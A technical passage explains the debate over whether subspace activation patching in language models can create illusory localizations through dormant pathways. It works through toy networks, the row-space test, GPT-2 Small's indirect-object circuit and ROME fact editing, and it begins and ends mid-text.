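|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Whole hidden state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

After the swap along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the third unit still holds the base value of 1, but the network outputs 5. The second unit's output weight of 2 cancels the factor of one half in the derivation. With a weight of 1, the output would be 3.

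A search that looks only at outputs has no reason to prefer the third unit. For any unit vector $v$, the output after a swap from $x'$ into $x$ is

$$x + (x'-x)\,(v^{\top}w_1)(v^{\top}w_2),$$

so the swap is exact whenever the product of the two brackets is 1. Infinitely many directions satisfy this condition, including the third unit and $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, and others overshoot the target. Testing on new inputs wouldn't help, since the formula holds for all inputs. There is evidence that searches in language models also take such routes when they are available. When researchers added silent pathways to pretrained models, DAS sent most of its successes on one task through them, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

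### The row-space test

For a direction $v$ in the hidden activations of an MLP layer, $W_{out}$ can be used to test whether patching activates a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues split $v$ into $v_{\text{null}}$, its component in the nullspace of $W_{out}$, and $v_{\text{row}}$, its component in the row space. They patch along $v$, then along $v_{\text{row}}$ alone. If most of the effect survives, this is evidence against a dormant pathway. If it disappears, the original patch depended on differences along $v_{\text{null}}$, which can't affect the rest of the network. They also compare how much ordinary activations vary along the two components. If the effect comes from a dormant pathway, the activations should vary much more along $v_{\text{null}}$.

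The ICLR 2024 version of the paper has a fourth author, Atticus Geiger, who was lead author of the work that introduced DAS. In this version, Makelov and colleagues use this test to state their claim about real models. They hypothesise that in some pretrained transformers, patching certain directions in the MLP layers strongly shifts probability towards the source's answer, but that the shift is much smaller once the nullspace part is removed. They report such a direction in GPT-2 Small.

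The strongest challenge to the test came from the group that developed DAS, again including Geiger. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied the test to the third unit of the toy network, which is supposed to be the honest carrier of the signal. The row space of the output weights consists of the multiples of (0, 2, 1), so the third unit splits into

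$$(0, 0, 1) = \underbrace{(0, -0.4, 0.8)}_{v_{\text{null}}} + \underbrace{(0, 0.4, 0.2)}_{v_{\text{row}}}.$$

The dot product of the difference (4, 0, 4) with $v_{\text{row}}$ is 0.8. Adding 0.8 times $v_{\text{row}}$ to the base state raises the output by 0.8, to 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test seems to reject the right answer.

The multiplication is correct, but this operation is not a swap along the direction of $v_{\text{row}}$, because the swap formula needs a unit vector and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.447. Using it both to measure and to write the difference multiplies the change by 0.447 twice, which gives the factor of 0.2. With the unit vector $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt5$, the swap adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), the hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), the output is 5, and the third unit keeps its full effect.

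Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the code for the original experiments rescales these vectors. They expect rescaling to make the third unit look even worse because the vectors have lengths below one, but it has the opposite effect. The table shows both calculations for three directions. All natural hidden states lie along the last direction, so swapping the component along it replaces the whole state.

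| Direction | Output after the full swap | Row-space part, not rescaled | Row-space part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit, $(0,0,1)$ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| "Illusory" direction, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Whole state, $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$ | 5 | 1.4 | 5 |

Without rescaling, even whole-state patching would fail the test, and by a wider margin than the illusory direction does. With rescaling, all three pass. The objection therefore doesn't count against the test, but the toy network doesn't support the test either, because the illusory direction passes when it was meant to fail.

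The toy network's output is a single number, so its row space is a line. The row-space part of any direction, if nonzero, lies along that line. Natural hidden states vary along the line because the third unit contributes to it. So the row-space part of the illusory direction isn't dormant in this network, even though the second unit is.

Wu and colleagues also draw a wider lesson, that a faithful representation will usually have some component in the nullspace of later weights. This is true, but it is not a problem for the test when done correctly. Let $s$ be the share of the measured difference that comes from the row-space part, $s = v_{\text{row}}^{\top}(h_s-h_b)\,/\,v^{\top}(h_s-h_b)$. Removing the nullspace part multiplies the change in the MLP layer's output by

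$$\frac{s}{\lVert v_{\text{row}}\rVert^2}.$$

If $v$ points along the difference between the two activations, $s$ equals $\lVert v_{\text{row}}\rVert^2$ and the factor is 1, even if most of $v$ lies in the nullspace. If the row-space part of $v$ is dormant, both $s$ and the factor are zero.

### When the signal goes around the site

In a transformer, information in the residual stream can bypass an MLP layer, but in the toy network everything passes through the hidden layer. We can add a bypass by replacing the third unit with a direct connection from input to output. The hidden layer then has only the first two units, with state $(x, 0)$, and the output is $x + 2h_2$, where $h_2$ is the second unit's activation.

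Patching from 5 into 1 along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives the hidden state (3, 2) and the output $1 + 2\times2 = 5$, as before. But the row space now contains only the second unit, which is zero for every input, so patching along the row-space part leaves the output at 1, as does replacing the whole hidden layer. The test now distinguishes a direction that works through a dormant pathway from one that carries the signal.

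Deleting the direction would not reveal the problem. If a researcher projects $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ out of the hidden state (1, 0), the state becomes (0.5, −0.5) and the output falls from 1 to 0. The network would seem to need the direction to copy its input, even though it would still output 1 if she set the first unit to any constant or removed the hidden layer.

Comparing the direction's effect with that of whole-state patching also distinguishes the two networks. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call a learned effect inflated when it exceeds the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. By that definition, the illusory direction's effect is not inflated in the three-unit network, since both swaps change the output by 4. In the network with the direct connection, patching the direction again changes the output by 4, but whole-state patching leaves it unchanged, so the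 effect is inflated.

A method that doesn't reward changes in the output might avoid these directions. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into subspaces that share as little information as possible. In the two-unit layer, the projections on $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and on $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ are both $x/\sqrt2$, so each determines the other, and such a method wouldn't produce this split. It would instead separate the original units, because one is constant and so shares no information with the other. This criterion would help little in the three-unit network, where the first and third units both hold $x$.

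The three-unit network therefore shows that a perfect swap does not identify a unique direction, and that swapping along a mixture of units can work even when swapping each unit separately does nothing. It cannot show whether the row-space test is reliable. The only reason it gives to regard the third unit as the true carrier is the way its inventors wrote down the weights.

### Rotating the hidden layer

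Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this last point themselves. The toy network has no nonlinear function, so one can rotate its hidden layer, adjust the weights to match and get the same outputs. They choose new axes that exchange the roles of the directions:

| New axis | Value for input $x$ | Output weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ | $0.71x$ | 1.41 | Carries the signal |
| $(-1, 1, -2)/\sqrt6$ | $-1.22x$ | 0 | Disconnected |
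| $(-1, 1, 1)/\sqrt3$ | 0 | 1.73 | Dormant |

In these coordinates, the "illusory" direction is the only one that carries the input to the output. The original third unit is now $-0.82$ times the disconnected axis plus $0.58$ times the dormant axis, so a researcher who had started with the rotated network would have called that unit illusory.

We can't tell which swap is illusory by checking which one produces the less natural hidden state. All natural hidden states have the form $(t, 0, t)$. Patching the illusory direction gives (3, 2, 1), which is 2.45 from the nearest natural state. Patching the third unit, which is not illusory, gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 away and therefore less natural by this measure.

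Wu and colleagues use a different rotation to make a related point. They keep the third unit and replace the first two with $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. In these coordinates the three contributions to the output are $x$, $-x$ and $x$, and the network computes

$$x - x + x.$$

This also copies a number. Replacing the first term in the base run gives $5 - 1 + 1 = 5$, and replacing the third gives $1 - 1 + 5 = 5$. Under this description, the swap along the illusory direction changes one of two positive copies of the input. Both descriptions are causal abstractions of the network, each with its own alignment map.

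Wu and colleagues point out that a researcher can still tell the two alignments apart by swapping every variable in each. Replacing the middle term gives $1 - 5 + 1 = -3$, an output that no swap of a single original unit produces. This shows that the variables are different, but not which of them the network "really" uses. They expect that sufficiently complex networks will still have several fully correct abstractions.

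They therefore object to the word "illusion" and call the effect "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". Inputs produce activations in one region of the space, changes in another region have no effect on the output of later weights, and there is no reason for the two regions to be at right angles. They add that interchange interventions stay within the region of natural activations by construction. At a single site, this is true of whole-state patching but not of subspace patching. No input produces the state (3, 2, 1) or (1, 0, 5).

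### Natural units and cancelling signals

When the signal bypasses the site, rotating the hidden layer is not enough to exchange the roles of the directions. In the network with the direct connection, the new axes would have to mix the hidden units with that connection. In a transformer, they would have to mix an MLP layer's hidden activations with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues argue that this divides up a model poorly, because its components do different kinds of work. Tasks that rearrange text from the prompt rely mostly on attention heads, while researchers have linked MLP layers to the recall of facts and common word pairs. Makelov and colleagues accept that the label "illusory" would be much harder to defend if one could freely combine components.

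However, even a single MLP layer can also be described as containing two real signals that normally cancel. The sum and the difference of a disconnected and a dormant direction both vary with the input, and both affect the output. In the two-unit layer, the sum contributes $x$ and the difference contributes $-x$. On this description, the swap separates the two signals by changing only one. Whole-state patching can't do this because it changes both.

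Makelov and colleagues consider this description possible but unlikely. They note that whole attention heads sometimes work against each other, for example when one suppresses a word that others promote, but they doubt that networks often contain strong features whose effects cancel almost exactly. They also found an even more effective direction in GPT-2 after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so the direction doesn't seem to depend on anything the layer has learned.

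The result with random weights is more persuasive than the argument from improbability. For any disconnected and dormant pair, the contributions of the sum and the difference cancel exactly by algebra, just as zero can be written as $x - x$ for any $x$. Training would be unlikely to produce two separately useful signals and then balance them, but this cancellation requires no such coincidence. Finding a direction of this kind in a random layer suggests that the pair reflects a choice of coordinates rather than something the model learned.

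### Why an idle MLP layer is likely to contain such a direction

Suppose one component writes a binary feature into the residual stream along a direction $r$, a later component reads it, and the MLP layers in between play no part in the task. Studies of how models perform particular tasks often find this arrangement. Makelov and colleagues assume that throughout these layers the projection on $r$ separates inputs with different values of the feature, and that changing the projection has the same effect on the output as changing the feature. With two further assumptions, they argue that each of these MLP layers probably contains a direction such that swapping activations along it between inputs has the same effect on the output as changing the feature.

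The first is that the layer can write along $r$. If $W_{out}$ has full rank, meaning that its outputs can point in any direction in the residual stream, some hidden vector produces $r$. The shortest such vector is $W_{out}^{+}r$, where $W_{out}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. In GPT-2 Small, the $W_{out}$ matrices have full rank, and very few directions are close to unreachable. Since the layer isn't involved in the task, its activations along this vector should hardly vary with the feature, which makes the direction dormant.

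The second assumption is that the feature leaves a trace in the nullspace of $W_{out}$. The layer's first matrix preserves the information it receives from the residual stream, but the nonlinear function that follows could destroy it. To test how much of the geometry survives in GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues took differences between activations and computed the inner products of pairs of those differences. They did this before the nonlinear function, and again after applying it and projecting the result onto the nullspace. The first set of inner products explained about 80% or more of the variance in the second in every layer except the earliest. They prove that if the two sets were exactly proportional, any two groups of inputs that a linear classifier could separate before the function and projection would remain separable afterward.

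They also scaled a random direction to 1% of the residual stream's average length, then added it to the stream on some inputs and subtracted it on others. A linear classifier using the layer's hidden activations distinguished the two cases with 87% accuracy, which rose to 99.6% when the scale was 10%. Because the classifier could use the whole hidden activation, this result is less direct evidence about the nullspace than the comparison of products.

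The argument makes the existence of such directions plausible but says little about their strength. If the two runs differ by $\delta$ along the disconnected direction, the swap moves the residual stream along $r$ by

$$\frac{\delta}{2\,\lVert W_{out}^{+}r\rVert}.$$

The effect along $r$ could be too small to change an answer if the feature is only weakly present in the nullspace, or if the layer needs a large hidden vector to write along $r$. The supporting measurements also come from one small model. Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common, but they think the evidence from language models is weak.

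If both groups are right about how common these directions are, a successful one-dimensional swap in an MLP layer between two communicating components is weak evidence that the layer takes part, because one would expect some success even if it did not. Makelov and colleagues add that if every such swap revealed a real mechanism, nearly all the intermediate MLP layers would be involved in every task of this kind, whereas detailed studies usually find that only a few components matter.

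"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" recommends searching in the residual stream, because every update to a token position passes through it, and then checking the result with experiments that look beyond the final output. The toy network shows the value and the limit of this advice. Its hidden layer is a bottleneck, so the input must be represented there, and a successful swap can't be misleading on that point. But many directions in the layer give perfect swaps, so the bottleneck doesn't identify which one to call the variable.

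### Whether "illusion" is the right word

The two groups disagree less about the mathematics than about what a successful swap should explain. Wu and colleagues would regard a confirmed case in a language model as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation by which to judge another illusory, and that they can't conclusively rule out a role for any particular MLP layer. They base their argument on several observations about how models are organised. Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference paper, which kept "illusion" in its title and says that patching can "fabricate" a variable.

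For a claim about where a computation happens, the choice of word matters less than whether ordinary outputs depend on the site. In the network with the direct connection, someone might conclude from the successful swap that the network copies its input through the hidden layer. They would then expect removing that layer to change the output, but the output would stay the same.

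## The name-position experiment in GPT-2

In the toy networks, the weights show which pathway carries the signal, but nobody can read this from a language model's weights. To look for the effect in a language model, Makelov and colleagues therefore needed a task for which other researchers had already worked out which components matter. They chose one that a team led from Redwood Research had studied in GPT-2 Small.

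### How GPT-2 Small chooses between two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. It can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. Its accuracy is lower when the right name must outscore every other word in the vocabulary. By that measure, it was right about 91% of the time on Makelov and colleagues' test prompts, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the task to study the model's mistakes, reports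 an accuracy of 79.7%.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads that together produce most of it. They worked backwards from the logits, checking at each step which heads influenced the components they had already found. To measure a head's influence on a component, they replaced the head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the path to that component.

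Three *Name Mover heads* in layers 9 and 10 produce the answer, counting GPT-2 Small's twelve layers from 0. At the last token, they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Where an attention head attends depends on a query, which it computes from the residual stream at its own position and compares with a key at each earlier position. The Name Movers' queries depend on four *S-Inhibition heads* in layers 7 and 8, where S stands for the subject, here "John". These heads add information to the residual stream at the last token about which name to avoid. When Wang and colleagues replaced this information, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

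The information takes two forms. A position signal steers the Name Movers away from the place where the repeated name first appeared, whatever the name is. A token signal steers them away from "John", wherever it appears. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name, and patched them into the original run. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 with the token signal inverted, to −0.99 with the position signal inverted, and to −3.16 with both inverted. These results are close to

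$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

where $p$ and $t$ stand for the position and token signals and equal 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one. The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much.

The MLP in layer 8 comes after all four S-Inhibition heads and before the Name Movers, so it is the kind of idle layer in which Makelov and colleagues expected a misleading direction. The evidence that it is idle came from removing MLP layers one at a time, by fixing each layer's output at its average over sentences with unrelated names. Only removing the first one had a large effect. Further tests were still needed to show that the layer-8 MLP is idle. Removing all the later MLP layers together made the wrong name more likely than the right one, so some of them must contribute something. Removing a component can also understate its role. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name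 Movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over.

### One variable, two sites

Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal. Their high-level model has one binary variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. In a typical pair, the source is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the base is "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary" in both. In the source, GPT-2 must avoid the second name. If a patch transfers this information to the base, where the second name is "Mary", GPT-2 should output "John". This answer is wrong for both prompts, so a patch can't succeed by copying the source's answer.

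The experiment used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden activation of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. Training used several hundred pairs of base and source prompts. In half of the pairs, both prompts had the same two names, and in the other half, all four names were different. The objective was to raise the logit of the name that the source's position signal would select, relative to the other name. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that were absent from training.

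Their main measure is the *fractional logit difference decrease* (FLDD),

$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before the patch}},$$

averaged over prompts. The logit difference is the right name's logit minus the repeated name's. A patch with no effect scores 0%, one that makes the two names equally likely scores 100%, and one that exactly reverses the model's preference scores 200%. A negative score means that the patch made the model more confident of the right name. On the test prompts the average logit difference was about 3.3, which gives the right name 27 times the probability of the repeated one.

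They also reported how often the patch made the model answer with the repeated name, which is the IIA for their high-level model. Every test swap should change the answer, so a site with no effect on the answer scores 0%. The table gives the FLDD of each patch, with IIA in brackets.

| Direction | Full direction | Row-space part | Nullspace part | Whole activation at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
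| Learned, in the MLP | 46.7% (4.2%) | 13.5% (0.2%) | 0% (0%) | −8% (0%) |
| Learned, in the residual stream | 140.7% (74.8%) | 127.5% (63.1%) | 13.9% (0.4%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Gradient, in the residual stream | 111.5% (45.1%) | 106.5% (40.6%) | 2.2% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

### The direction in the MLP

Patching the learned MLP direction removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name. On a prompt with the average logit difference, the right name would go from 27 times as probable as the other name to about 6 times as probable. This is close to the 50% decrease that Wang and colleagues' figures imply for inverting the whole token signal. But replacing the layer's entire activation, including any position information, slightly increased the preference for the right name, so the layer doesn't normally carry the position signal to the Name Movers.

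The row-space test supports the same conclusion. The learned direction has a component of length 0.75 in the row space of $W_{out}$ and one of length 0.65 in the nullspace, close to the equal mixture that gives the strongest effect through a dormant direction. (A random direction would have components of about 0.5 and 0.87.) Without the nullspace component, only 29% of the effect remained. If the logit difference responds in proportion to the layer's output, the row-space component accounts for 16% of the activation difference between the two runs along the learned direction, and the other 84% comes from the nullspace component, which cannot affect anything downstream.

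Makelov and colleagues also projected the layer's contribution to the residual stream onto a direction to which the Name Movers' attention is sensitive. This projection depended only weakly on the order of the names in ordinary runs, but strongly and with the opposite sign after the patch. The patch had made the layer produce a stronger position signal than it produces on its own.

A single direction might mislead if the layer represents position in many dimensions, so the researchers repeated the search with 100 dimensions. This raised FLDD to 62% and IIA to 13%. They then split each of the 100 basis vectors into its row-space and nullspace components and patched the 200-dimensional subspace they span. This subspace contains the original one, but patching it can no longer turn a difference in the nullspace into a change in the row space. FLDD fell to 17% and IIA to 2%.

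Overfitting doesn't explain the effect either. DAS did overfit when Makelov and colleagues trained it on sentences with only two names and one template, but even then it achieved little in layers far from the S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads. The directions in the table came from the larger dataset.

To address the remaining doubt about whether the layer matters, they repeated the experiment with an MLP layer that could not have learned anything. They gave it random weights and biases, scaled so that its outputs were about as large as the real layer's, and trained a DAS direction on its hidden activations. They left the real layer in place, because replacing it might have made the model produce nonsense, and added to its output only the change that the patch caused in the random layer's output. The resulting direction reduced the logit difference even more than the direction found in the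 trained layer did.

This control is the experiment's best evidence against reading the successful patch as a discovery about the MLP. It fits Makelov and colleagues' argument that an idle layer can contain such a direction without learned weights. In their words, the existence of the direction is "less about *what* information MLP8 contains, and more about *where* MLP8 is". The evidence that the trained layer is idle is the −8% from patching the whole activation. The control cannot show this, since a useful layer would contain such directions too.

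### The direction in the residual stream

The residual stream carries the S-Inhibition heads' signal past the layer-8 MLP to the Name Movers. A patch in the MLP leaves that signal in place and can only add a competing one. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream after layer 8 instead, because the stream is a bottleneck at each token position and a patch there intercepts the signal. The experiments in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* follow this advice.

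The row-space test has to be adapted here because every direction in the stream can affect some later component. Makelov and colleagues used the three Name Movers' query matrices. Together these read 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and the test treats the other 576 as the nullspace. A random direction would have a component of length 0.5 in the part that the Name Movers read, but the learned direction had one of length 0.91. Removing its nullspace component lowered the FLDD only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

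Makelov and colleagues also derived a direction without using DAS or the model's final answers. For each prompt, they computed the gradient of the difference between the Name Movers' attention scores for the two names, with respect to the stream after layer 8. A small change to the stream shifts this difference most when it is made along the gradient. They averaged the gradients over many prompts, which should cancel whatever is specific to particular names and leave the position signal. The resulting direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the learned one, while two random directions would typically have about 0.03. This corresponds to an angle of 39 degrees, so the two directions are related but far from identical. They conjecture that the learned direction has the stronger effect because it can also influence heads other than the three Name Movers.

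Of all the heads and MLP layers, only the S-Inhibition heads wrote different amounts along the learned direction depending on which name came first, so the position signal comes from these heads. Patching the MLP direction also moves the residual stream along roughly the learned direction, but in ordinary runs the layer-8 MLP doesn't write the position signal along it.

The conference version of the paper goes too far in arguing that, because the stream is a bottleneck, a direction in it cannot work through a dormant pathway. The bottleneck and the 123.6% from patching the whole stream show that the position signal is present at this site, but not which direction holds it. A direction in the stream could still mix a nearly disconnected part with a dormant one. The evidence against this comes from the other checks, which connect the direction to the heads that write the signal and the heads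 that read it. The stream is also a bottleneck only for the last token, since later heads can still attend to earlier positions.

The learned direction in the residual stream passes the row-space test, but patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole stream. The whole-stream patch gives 123.6%, close to the 128% that follows from Wang and colleagues' result for inverting the position signal alone, so it is roughly the response expected when the position signal changes and the token signal still opposes "John". The gradient direction has a smaller effect than the whole-stream patch, while the learned direction's effect is 17 points larger. By Tanyel and Ayvaz's definition, the learned direction's effect is therefore inflated at both sites, though much more in the MLP, where the gap is 55 points. Patching 100 dimensions in the stream gave an FLDD of 190%, about what Wang and colleagues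 got by inverting both signals, even though the source prompts in this experiment invert only one. Passing the row-space test is thus good evidence about the path an effect takes, but it doesn't show that the effect is the right size.

### Does an IIA of 4% mean that the search found nothing?

In their reply, Wu and colleagues repeated the search with the same model and dataset code, training on 200 pairs and testing on an unseen template. They obtained nearly the same IIA: 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP's hidden activation. Boundless DAS gave 61% and 1%. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4% as "a failure to find any relevant structure", because GPT-2 Small gets about 92% of these prompts right and they had seen IIA of around 85% in Alpaca, even on altered tasks. On this reading, there is no illusion to explain, because DAS found almost nothing in the MLP.

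They think FLDD creates the appearance of a finding. Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the other name the rest. A patch that lowers this to 0.5025 halves the logit difference, for an FLDD of about 50%, but leaves the model's behaviour practically unchanged. The arithmetic is right, and it is a good reason to report the original logit difference next to the percentage. But GPT-2 Small clearly favours the right name on this task. Starting from the average logit difference, and counting only the two names, an FLDD of 46.7% lowers the right name's probability from 96% to 85%, which roughly quadruples the probability of a wrong answer.

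Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that models spread a signal over several components. Four heads write the position signal and three heads do most of the reading, so changing one component would often not change the answer even if that component mattered. Changing three components that each had as large an effect as the MLP direction would reliably change the answer.

Wu and colleagues' own results support this point. They trained a direction in each attention head of layer 8 separately, and every head scored an IIA of 0%, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as S-Inhibition heads. When Wu and colleagues searched over all the layer's heads together and left out one at a time, omitting either of these two lowered IIA the most. Even the pair together scored less than 20%. Wu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the information is distributed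 across heads. But then an IIA of zero for one component can't show that the component plays no part, so the MLP's 4% doesn't show that the MLP is irrelevant.

Another result in their replication favours the dormant-pathway explanation, although they don't present it that way. They trained directions in the MLP layer's output as well as in its hidden activation. The output comes after $W_{out}$ has discarded everything in its nullspace, so a patch there can't use a difference that the layer normally discards. IIA for the output directions was 0% in every layer. The gap between 4% and 0% is small and could be partly noise, but it is in the direction one would expect if the 4% depended on the nullspace.

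Wu and colleagues also object to the plots of activations along the row-space and nullspace components, in which the nullspace component distinguishes the two name orders much better. They point out that an activation can be strongly correlated with a concept and have little causal effect. This is correct, but the main argument relies on interventions, namely the three patches in the MLP with effects of 46.7%, 13.5% and −8%, rather than on those plots.

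The two metrics answer different questions. IIA tests whether a swap produces the answer that the high-level model predicts, and for the claim that this MLP direction alone holds the position variable, 4% is a clear refutation. A researcher who required a high IIA would not have made that claim. FLDD measures how far a swap moves the output, so it can detect a component that supplies part of a signal. It is also less closely tied to behaviour than it may seem. Makelov and colleagues say that an FLDD above 100% means the patch more often than not makes the model prefer the repeated name, but the gradient direction averaged 111.5% and changed only 45% of the answers. Large effects on some prompts may have raised the average, or a third word may sometimes have won. (The preprint counts a change when the model outputs the repeated name, and the conference version by Makelov and colleagues when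 that name overtakes the right one, but both give the same figures.)

Neither metric shows whether an effect follows the network's usual route. IIA is a thresholded version of the same logit difference, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note, so it can also exceed the result of whole-state patching. In the residual stream, it was 74.8%, compared with 54.8% for whole-state patching. Comparing the MLP direction with the whole activation and with the row-space part exposed the false localization. This comparison works with either metric if the effect is large enough to register. On the name task, a low IIA would have been enough to reject the direction. But IIA won't always be low for such directions, because in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts, directions with the same dependence on the nullspace did change the model's answers.

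## Why a fact can be edited where it is not stored

Researchers can replace a fact that a language model recalls, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, by changing the weights of a single MLP layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that this works about as well in layers where the standard method of locating facts finds little sign of the fact, though one would expect it to work best in the layer that stores it. Makelov and colleagues think dormant pathways explain this result, because the weight change is algebraically almost the same as patching along one direction.

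### Locating facts and editing them

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced both the locating method and the editing method. The locating method, causal tracing, uses three runs. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, random noise added to the subject tokens' initial vectors usually makes the model lose the answer. The third run keeps the noise but restores the clean activation at one site, and the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures that site's effect. This is whole-state patching with the clean run as the source, except that the noisy base is not an ordinary input.

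In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

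To test this, Meng and colleagues edited facts with a method they called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In GPT-2 XL, ROME made a false answer more probable than the true one for nearly every fact, and on 96% of reworded prompts. Edits generalized best at the 18th layer, close to where tracing had found the largest effects, and the researchers took this as confirmation that these layers store the facts.

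Their comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues instead asked whether each fact is easiest to edit where tracing places it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, recalled correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers and applied ROME separately at nine of them. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}},$$

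where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT (which spreads an edit over several layers) normally change. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

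The average rewrite score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and the 94.7% probably mostly reflects how badly edits work in the last layer. But the result also held for other measures of success, for GPT-2 XL and for a second dataset. Hase and colleagues then tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. It added the most when the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is nearly the same task as the tracing experiment.

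Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what the model gathers over five or ten others. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If that is true, a successful edit in one of these layers cannot show which of them held the fact before the edit.

### What a rank-one edit changes

ROME changes only the down-projection $W_{out}$ of one MLP layer. It treats this matrix as a memory that returns a value, the layer's output, when given a key, the hidden activation. The key $k$ is the hidden activation at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before it. Gradient descent finds the value $z$, an output vector that makes the model give the new answer while changing its other predictions about the subject as little as possible. The edited matrix is

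$$W'_{out} = W_{out} + ab^{\top}, \qquad b = C^{-1}k, \qquad a = \frac{z - W_{out}k}{b^{\top}k},$$

where $C$ is an estimate, from Wikipedia text, of how hidden activations vary and covary. Multiplying out shows that $W'_{out}k = z$, as intended. For any other hidden activation $h$, the edit adds $(b^{\top}h)\,a$ to the layer's output. The factor $C^{-1}$ keeps this side effect small. Makelov and colleagues prove that, if activations are normally distributed around zero, no other rank-one edit that returns $z$ for $k$ adds less variance to the layer's output.

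The formula works whether or not the old matrix held the old fact. In the earlier example of a small network with a direct connection from input to output, the hidden layer has the state $(x, 0)$ and the output weights $(0, 2)$, so it contributes nothing and the network copies its input. To make the network output 5 for the input 1, the layer has to add 4. With $k = (1, 0)$, an edit with $a = 4$ and $b = (1, 0)$ changes the output weights to $(4, 2)$, and the network outputs $1 + 4 = 5$. The edit works by connecting a unit that had no effect before. It also changes the output for every other nonzero input. This is less of a problem in a real layer, where thousands of hidden dimensions make it easier to single out one subject.

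A rank-one edit therefore requires only that the hidden activation distinguish the subject from others and that later layers respond to what the edited layer writes at that position. A layer can meet both conditions even if it plays no part in recalling the fact.

### The link to patching

Patching a hidden activation $h$ along a unit vector $v$, with $h_s$ as the source activation, changes the layer's output by

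$$\big(v^{\top}(h_s - h)\big)\,W_{out}v,$$

while a rank-one edit changes it by $(b^{\top}h)\,a$. Each operation measures the activation along one direction and adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the output. The patch measures and writes with the same vector, whose length must be one. ROME chooses $a$ and $b$ separately and they can have any length, so it can write a much larger change. The patch also acts at one token in one run, whereas the edit acts at every token of every input.

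Makelov and colleagues found that the limit on length kept ordinary patches from reproducing ROME edits. They therefore allowed $v$ to have any length and used zero as the source, which turns $h$ into $h - (v^{\top}h)\,v$. This has the same effect on the layer's output as replacing $W_{out}$ with $W_{out} - W_{out}vv^{\top}$, which is itself a rank-one edit. The best imitation of a given ROME edit has the form

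$$v = \alpha W_{out}^{+}a + u,$$

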